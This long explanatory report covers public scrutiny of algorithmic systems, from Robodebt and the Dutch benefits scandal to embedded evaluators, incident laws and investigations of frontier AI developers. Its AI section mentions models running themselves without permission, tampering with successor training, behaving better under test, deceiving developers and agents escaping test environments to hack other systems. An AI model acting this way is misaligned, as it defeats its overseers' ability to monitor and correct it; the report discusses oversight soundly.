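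Lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student from west London, had been preparing to challenge the algorithm in court. Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020) links the reversal to that threat, but the firm's barristers worked on the case and so had reason to stress its importance. Ministers were also under pressure from pupils' protests and from decisions elsewhere in the UK. Scotland had dropped its own calculated grades on 11 August and Wales did so shortly before England, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. No court ruled on the algorithm, and it is impossible to say how much the threatened case contributed to the reversal.

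Ofqual's leaders later told the committee that the calculation had made grades fairer, though not fair enough for the public to accept. They had a point, because some teachers grade more generously than others, and the reversal rewarded the more generous teachers' pupils. But politicians found the reversal much easier to accept because it didn't take a place or a grade away from anyone who had just been promised it.

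### Why two corrections took years

The government could reverse the exam results quickly because it already had a complete set of replacement grades. It had collected no money from the pupils and accused none of them of dishonesty. Universities were about to fill their places, so a correction in October would have helped the pupils little.

If the debts were not real, the Dutch and Australian governments would have to repay people and give up expected savings, so an official who questioned the debts was also questioning the savings. The Dutch tax authority had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a budget measure to recover overpayments.

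Suspicion of fraud made the victims easier to ignore. Dutch ministers repeatedly heard about individual complaints, but their officials presented these as fraud cases, so a parent's protest sounded like an excuse. Responsibility was also split, since one ministry made the childcare policy and another collected the money, and each could blame the other.

Political influence probably mattered as well. Pupils had parents, teachers and head teachers in every constituency to speak for them, whereas people who owe money to a welfare agency rarely have such allies. Three cases can't show which of these differences was decisive. But the welfare agency's claimants are far more like the Dutch parents than like the pupils, because any of them might be a suspect.

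### SyRI and the right to check

A court can sometimes stop a system without finding that it made mistakes. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch public bodies combine personal data and use a risk model to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Seven parties challenged the law behind it. In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

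The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, but objected to the balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. Secrecy was a major reason for its objection. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) explains that the government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked. People could not find out how it was used to assess them, and the court could not check whether it was discriminatory.

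The SyRI claimants did not have to measure anything, because the government had to justify its intrusion and could not do so while hiding the method. In Rotterdam, by contrast, reporters needed almost two years and a good deal of luck to measure a model's biases. The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis* were more lenient than the Dutch court in SyRI and let courts keep using a commercial risk score as long as warnings accompanied it.

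The Dutch government did not appeal, so the judgment is final, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that campaigned against the system.

### From one detective to a department's rules in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation. At least two people, a detective and the magistrate who signed the warrant, had reviewed the match before the arrest. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had left out facts the magistrate needed.

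The suit also forced the city to provide documents and testimony. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams, these showed that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained officers in its dangers. Another detective could easily have made the same mistake. The ACLU of Michigan counts three known wrongful arrests in the city, all of Black people.

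The parties settled in June 2024. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The police agreed to stop arresting people based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a witness picking that person from a photo line-up held directly after the search. The rule on line-ups matters because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, and a witness may choose the same face for the same reason, so the line-up only seems to confirm the match.

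The settlement also requires the police to review every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant, and to tell the prosecutor if they had no independent evidence, according to ACLU (2024). A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, during which the department may not weaken these protections.

Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the department told reporters it had already introduced a dedicated policy with three separate sign-offs after the arrest. The improvements therefore can't all be credited to the lawsuit. But relaxing these rules before mid-2028 would breach a court-enforced agreement, whereas a police force can quietly relax its own policy.

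### Repayment and blame in 2026

Stopping a system is much quicker than compensating the people it harmed. In June 2026 an Australian judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 Robodebt victims, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). An earlier settlement had repaid the money the government collected and added A$112 million. Lawyers reopened it because of what the royal commission had uncovered. The commission could not award compensation, but its power to demand documents helped victims win more in court. The class actions have cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

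Few officials have suffered serious consequences. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that one had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the 2015 proposal for ministers. The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had been the responsible minister and later became prime minister. It will not refer the two for criminal prosecution, according to the welfare organisation ACOSS (2026). Unlike the royal commission, the NACC held no public hearings.

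The Dutch government is still working through parents' claims for additional damages. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation settles about 300 cases a month and would need to settle at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. At the present rate, the implied backlog of roughly 10,000 cases would last until 2029. Someone has to examine what happened to each family, so remedying a systematic error now requires thousands of individual case reviews.

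Faster payment can also send money to the wrong people. The finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to sources quoted in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). A government that has wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud can hardly start by treating their claims with suspicion, but generous rules leave less money and staff time for the worst cases. Better records from the start would have made this choice easier.

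### Who can sue and what a victory changes

A court can help only a claimant whom the law protects. On 25 November 2026 the Hague court held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of one benefits parent. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that the rules the tax authority broke protected the mother as the applicant and not her children. The children won because eight years of demands had pushed the family into severe hardship that the state could have foreseen, and the state had failed to consider the children's interests. The judges called the case exceptional and warned that other children could not simply rely on it. They have yet to set the damages. Eight days after the ruling, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) took the matter back to parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*,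 with questions to the state secretary.

Claimants also need money or a sponsor. Amato had help from Victoria Legal Aid, Williams from the ACLU, and Parfitt-Ford from Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. Someone with a wrongful debt of a few hundred dollars would rarely find it worth suing alone, and Williams's case took more than three years even with expert lawyers. A public inquiry spares victims the legal bill but passes the cost to taxpayers, and the Robodebt commission had a budget of about A$30 million.

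Judges may also defer to the government, accepting its view on matters they consider outside their role. They have good reasons to, since voters can remove a minister but not a judge, and judges know little about running a benefits office. But deferring to an agency is different from deferring to a legislature. The Dutch parliament had never clearly chosen the "all or nothing" rule. The Council of State accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, the authority then treated the rulings as proof that it had no choice, and each reinforced the other for years.

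A court victory may also do little to prevent future harm. Compensation goes to people whom a system has already harmed, and a judgment normally covers only the law or practice in dispute. According to Privacy First, Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. But the city's own fraud model, which was not part of the case, kept scoring welfare recipients until 2021.

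## Public scrutiny of frontier AI developers

The Dutch parents and the people billed under Robodebt had letters they could show to a reporter or a judge. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people outside these companies often have no such evidence. A new model may write the company's code and help train its successor for months before any customer can use it. If it misbehaves during that time, probably only employees will notice. The EU's register of high-risk systems wouldn't help outsiders notice, because it lists products that companies are putting on the market.

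*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the last version saved in training, shortly before release. By then, a model could already have set itself running without permission inside the company or tampered with the training of the next model. Apollo cites a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and notes that the breach began much earlier in development than such tests take place. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo wanted to be an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument doesn't depend on who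 does the testing.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

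The secrecy is easy to justify here because publishing the methods could help criminals before banks changed their software. But it need not be permanent. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before publishing it. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer, but a government could still set a date for reviewing whether the methods should stay secret.

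Companies withhold some information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons, and lists details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and a factor of two

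AI developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, which anyone can read, quote and criticise. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what the company will do if a model has them. A system card gives the test results for one model, usually on release. But the company chooses most of what these documents contain.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

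OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to both the Californian law and the EU's AI Act, applies to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use, the stage that worries Apollo most, only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

A company can also be more confident in public than in private. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An outside evaluator read both the public and private versions of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the private version, Anthropic estimated a factor just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible.

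The evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

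### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR gained access to companies' internal information in stages. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and the raw text those models produce while reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

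In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for six METR staff, comparing them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the METR staff have company laptops and desks and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

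METR's first large study at Anthropic had started in August, under broader terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

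No system card could have given the public this information, but the public can't verify it. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

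The published statistics leave a lot of room for disagreement. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A result of 1.1 would mean that the pace had hardly changed, while 2.9 would mean that the company was making almost three years of its earlier progress in one. An outside statistician would want the redacted evidence to choose between these figures, and might interpret it differently from METR, which says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

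### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access on 12 September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

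Apollo and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their terms in some detail. The table compares these with METR's October terms at Anthropic.

| | What the evaluators see | What they may publish | How the company can limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
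| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; information from talks with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Control of scope; redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, and selected tests of their behaviour | Findings about released models only | Approval of staff, decisions on further access, redactions of non-public information |

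Transluce's staff will study a model that only OpenAI employees can use, and they will publish no results about it. Their complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but part of the same organisation.

The evaluators have the right to describe these limits. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI won't confirm something Apollo Research heard from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency". They make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow test as a general approval, but they don't replace missing evidence.

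OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles the company published in September included time to fix findings before they are made public. Delay makes sense for a flaw that somebody could exploit, but much less for a finding that the company's own safety tests are weak, because attackers gain little from learning that and the public may need to know it before the next model comes out.

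Safety researchers soon complained that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access and that discussions were continuing. Researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo was at least free to complain in public less than three weeks after the announcement, though only OpenAI can widen the access.

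### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Evaluators see what a company has agreed to show them. Incident-reporting laws require companies to disclose some failures, though mostly to governments.

California's act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, which partly fills the gap in OpenAI's framework. The public can't request these documents, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

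New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and creates an office that will publish annual reports. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Here too, companies report to officials, who decide how much the public learns.

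A company must first recognise that it has to report an incident, and it has reasons not to. An employee who disagrees may be the only other source of information about it. California bars frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a catastrophic danger. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it doesn't apply to telling a newspaper. New York's act adds no whistleblower protection, so employees there rely on general labour law.

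EU law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The directive may not help an engineer in San Francisco much, however.

Reporting a problem inside the company first is not necessarily safer. AIWI, which advises people who work in AI, cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that a law protecting only those who go straight to the authorities would miss most of the people who need it. It doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier, because most people may tell their employer first.

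### Subpoenas and formal investigations

Government investigators can demand documents that a company would not willingly show an evaluator. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

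The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which lets investigators compare the promises in a company's published safety framework with its internal records. The company can ask a court to limit a subpoena but can't choose the investigators or redact their conclusions. The public normally sees little unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement. If the FTC finds that a company told customers the truth about a dangerous practice, consumer law might do little to address the danger.

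The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December 2026. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

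The Commission's powers may not reach these incidents. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could fully inspect a model that customers use but would have no authority over it during testing before release, even if it escaped from the test.

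### American testing before release

The US government's own testing programme has had more immediate consequences than any of these channels, but it reveals less to the public. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

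The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Government testers may be doing excellent work, but outsiders have no way to find out, or to learn whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Even in its heavily redacted report, METR disclosed what question it had asked, how long the work took and where evidence was missing. The government could publish as much about its own tests without helping an attacker.

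### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The public can't easily judge from single disclosures whether developers are becoming more open overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company on 100 indicators covering how it builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes an indicator that requires the company to name the program it uses to collect web pages and explain how website owners can opt out.

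| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in the first edition to 58 in the second, then fell to 40 in the third. For the first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so a good part of the increase came from asking companies for information. The later fall doesn't measure how much less the same companies disclosed, because the sample of companies changed between editions and the third edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, monitor use and report on it.

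*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* still found poor transparency after two years of public attention. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their main models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier companies scored in the middle, where they avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. A company can earn a high score by clearly describing a dangerous model, so a high score isn't evidence of safety. The index also relies on public disclosures, so METR's access at Anthropic adds little to a score unless it leads to publication.

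### Whether confidential access counts as public scrutiny

Evaluators with deep access can find things that journalists are unlikely to find. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold depended on a document that the public never saw. Customers could not have pooled complaints about it, because the question concerned work inside the company.

Confidentiality also makes it safer for companies to give METR access. METR sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). A newspaper that wants to publish can't offer a company the same assurance.

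Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, in part because METR depends on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a firm could not audit it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The comparison with bank examiners fails on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

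METR refuses payment, but it still depends on developers for the access its work requires, and it may lose that access if it offends them. So far METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic's public account and to disclose the redactions. This is good evidence of independence, though both sides wanted the relationship to succeed. Anthropic had also just urged the industry to slow down, so a finding that its models were improving quickly was not especially unwelcome.

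Another objection would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that words like "audit" and "verify" suggest that the science is more mature than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on existing tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. An accountant can certify a company's books in private because other accountants would apply much the same rules. AI evaluation has no such rules, so experts need to see each other's evidence. By this argument, Anthropic's redactions did the most harm where METR was most uncertain.

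No one outside the company gets to decide what to do about a finding, either. METR can estimate that progress has doubled in speed, but it can't decide for the public whether that is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

Expert access is therefore best treated as a way to detect faults. It becomes part of public scrutiny only to the extent that the evaluators can publish. METR's work at Anthropic narrowly qualifies because readers learned of a disagreement and could see where evidence was missing. Advice that Goodfire gives only to OpenAI's researchers would not qualify, however useful it is. Transluce's study will count as public scrutiny of the released models but not of the internal one.

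A law could supply most of what is missing by giving evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke, and by requiring that their unredacted reports go to a regulator or a committee of legislators cleared to read them. Many legislatures already oversee intelligence agencies through such committees. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. But much of the expertise is now in small nonprofits, and a government could pay them to evaluate models for the public.

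## When public scrutiny changes behaviour

An evaluator with a legal right of access can still write a report that changes nothing. An organisation will correct a fault under outside pressure only if the fault is visible to outsiders, somebody notices it and understands what it means, and somebody then acts on it.

Suppose that 80% of the faults in government algorithms leave some trace in material that outsiders can obtain. Outsiders notice half of these visible faults, understand half of the ones they notice, and get the organisation to act on half of the ones they understand. These numbers are invented. Each is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a step succeeds if the steps before it have succeeded, so they multiply:

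0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

| Change | Calculation | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Every fault becomes visible | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Every fault becomes visible, but the extra documents make each one harder to notice | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Outsiders notice every visible fault | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 20% |
| The last three steps all improve a little | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 27% |

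Perfect visibility adds only 2.5 percentage points because most of the faults still drop out at the other steps. With these numbers, a government would do better to spend extra money on people who read the records than on publishing more records.

The model leaves out faults that organisations correct before anyone notices. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before a new law first made their emissions public, according to Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) in *The Political Economy of Transparency*. But managers have little reason to act early once they have learned that nobody reads the figures.

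### Eight American disclosure laws

Governments required companies to publish information long before they worried about algorithms, so there is some evidence on how often every step in the chain occurs. Fung and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which users change their decisions because of new information and the organisation then responds to them. They distinguish a law that has effects from one that achieves its purpose. If nutrition labels meant to reduce heart disease lead shoppers to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but have not achieved their purpose.

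| What the law makes public | Rating by Fung and colleagues | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Highly effective | Investors use them routinely, and companies watch how investors react |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners see the grade at the door |
| Mortgage lending by race, income and area | Highly effective | Community groups and regulators put pressure on banks |
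| Nutrients in packaged food | Moderately effective | Some shoppers changed their habits, but many did not understand the labels |
| Toxic releases from factories | Moderately effective | Regulators used the figures, but home buyers mostly did not |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Some employers switched to safer chemicals, but many workers found the safety sheets confusing |
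| Hospital safety records | Ineffective | Patients kept relying on doctors, friends and family |
| Plans to close a plant | Ineffective | Workers got 60 days' notice but no new options |

The disclosure laws that worked gave people information they wanted, in a form they understood, when they were already making a decision. The organisation disclosing the information also had to notice how people reacted and have a reason to care. These requirements are hard to meet. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

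Benefit claimants can't switch to another welfare agency the way diners can switch restaurants over a poor grade. Mortgage lending is therefore a better guide than restaurants to what disclosure could do for claimants, because much of the pressure on lenders came from organised groups and regulators.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades became the favourite example of disclosure that works. On three evenings in November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their latest inspection grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, but cities in the county could delay it or opt out.

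In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not depended on hygiene before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

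Jin and Leslie used the fall in hospital admissions to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Better grades alone could not show this, because inspectors might simply have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates they identified. Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding, but began to question it while designing a randomised trial of grades in Seattle. They calculated that admissions fluctuate so much by chance that the trial would be unlikely to detect even a 20% fall.

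They therefore extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state and peaked in 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling years before the first grade card. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, after the peak, and they had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had missed. As a result, the south's recovery from the outbreak looked like an effect of the cards.

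Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules, and found the same "effect". Foodborne admissions had fallen by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of the region, so there was no extra decline in Los Angeles to attribute to the cards. The original statistical model also assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when foodborne illness was falling there and other digestive disorders were rising.

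In a published reply, Jin and Leslie accepted that admissions in Los Angeles had not fallen significantly more than in the rest of Southern California, but found a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the benefit would have had to spread across ten counties almost at once. By Jin and Leslie's own figures, Los Angeles restaurants had no card to display about 85% of the time in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak, however, appears to have come mainly from one large egg ranch, and producers and the state responded with pasteurisation, vaccination and testing.

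The outbreak is a much better explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did respond to the cards. But without the hospital result, the grades' effectiveness is unproven, because the Los Angeles scores could reflect either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, itself reports research that found grade inflation in San Diego.

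### Seeing a system without being able to govern it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people who want to open the "black box" of an algorithm often assume that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency. For example, an organisation can bury an important fact in a mass of documents, or carry on after exposure because nobody has the power to stop it. A system may also have changed by the time anyone has studied it. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the people, institutions and software together than look only inside the software.

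One reply is that outsiders don't need to understand the code. According to Dancy (2023) in *Artificial Justice*, justifying an algorithm's use always requires knowing how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If the algorithm predicts what a person will do, people also need to know which facts influence the prediction. Investigators can measure accuracy and errors statistically, and can find the influential facts by changing one input at a time, as reporters did with Rotterdam's fraud model.

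Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, also doubt that a black box can simply be opened. A single release of code would not be enough, so they propose "observability", which requires outsiders to study a system's behaviour over time and to have the capacity to learn from what they see.

These replies answer the objection about understanding better than the one about power. A claimants' group could know that a model wrongly flags single parents twice as often as others and still have no way to change it. Outside testing may also show that a model is unfair without revealing the cause, such as the gaps in Rotterdam's training data.

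### Six conditions for getting from disclosure to action

People have to be able to use information when they make a decision. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. An explicit warning about the same restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning. The welfare agency could similarly tell claimants in each letter about a delayed payment that a model flagged the claim, and how often such flags are wrong. Many more claimants would see that than would see a register entry.

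Somebody also has to be paid to interpret harder material. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there can be no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Studies of chemical safety sheets found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. The only documented cases where training and disclosure made a difference were in workplaces with unions, which could explain the sheets to their members, and more than 90% of private workplaces in the United States had no union (Fung and colleagues). Investors can hire analysts because they expect to profit from the advice, but benefit claimants can't, so a government, charity or newsroom has to pay for theirs.

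These experts and the measurements they rely on should be independent of the organisation being examined. American manufacturers could estimate their own toxic releases and change their method without notice, and some of the reductions they reported were not real. Critics can have interests too. Fung and colleagues point out that a local environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members. Claimants are better served when a second group can check the first group's figures.

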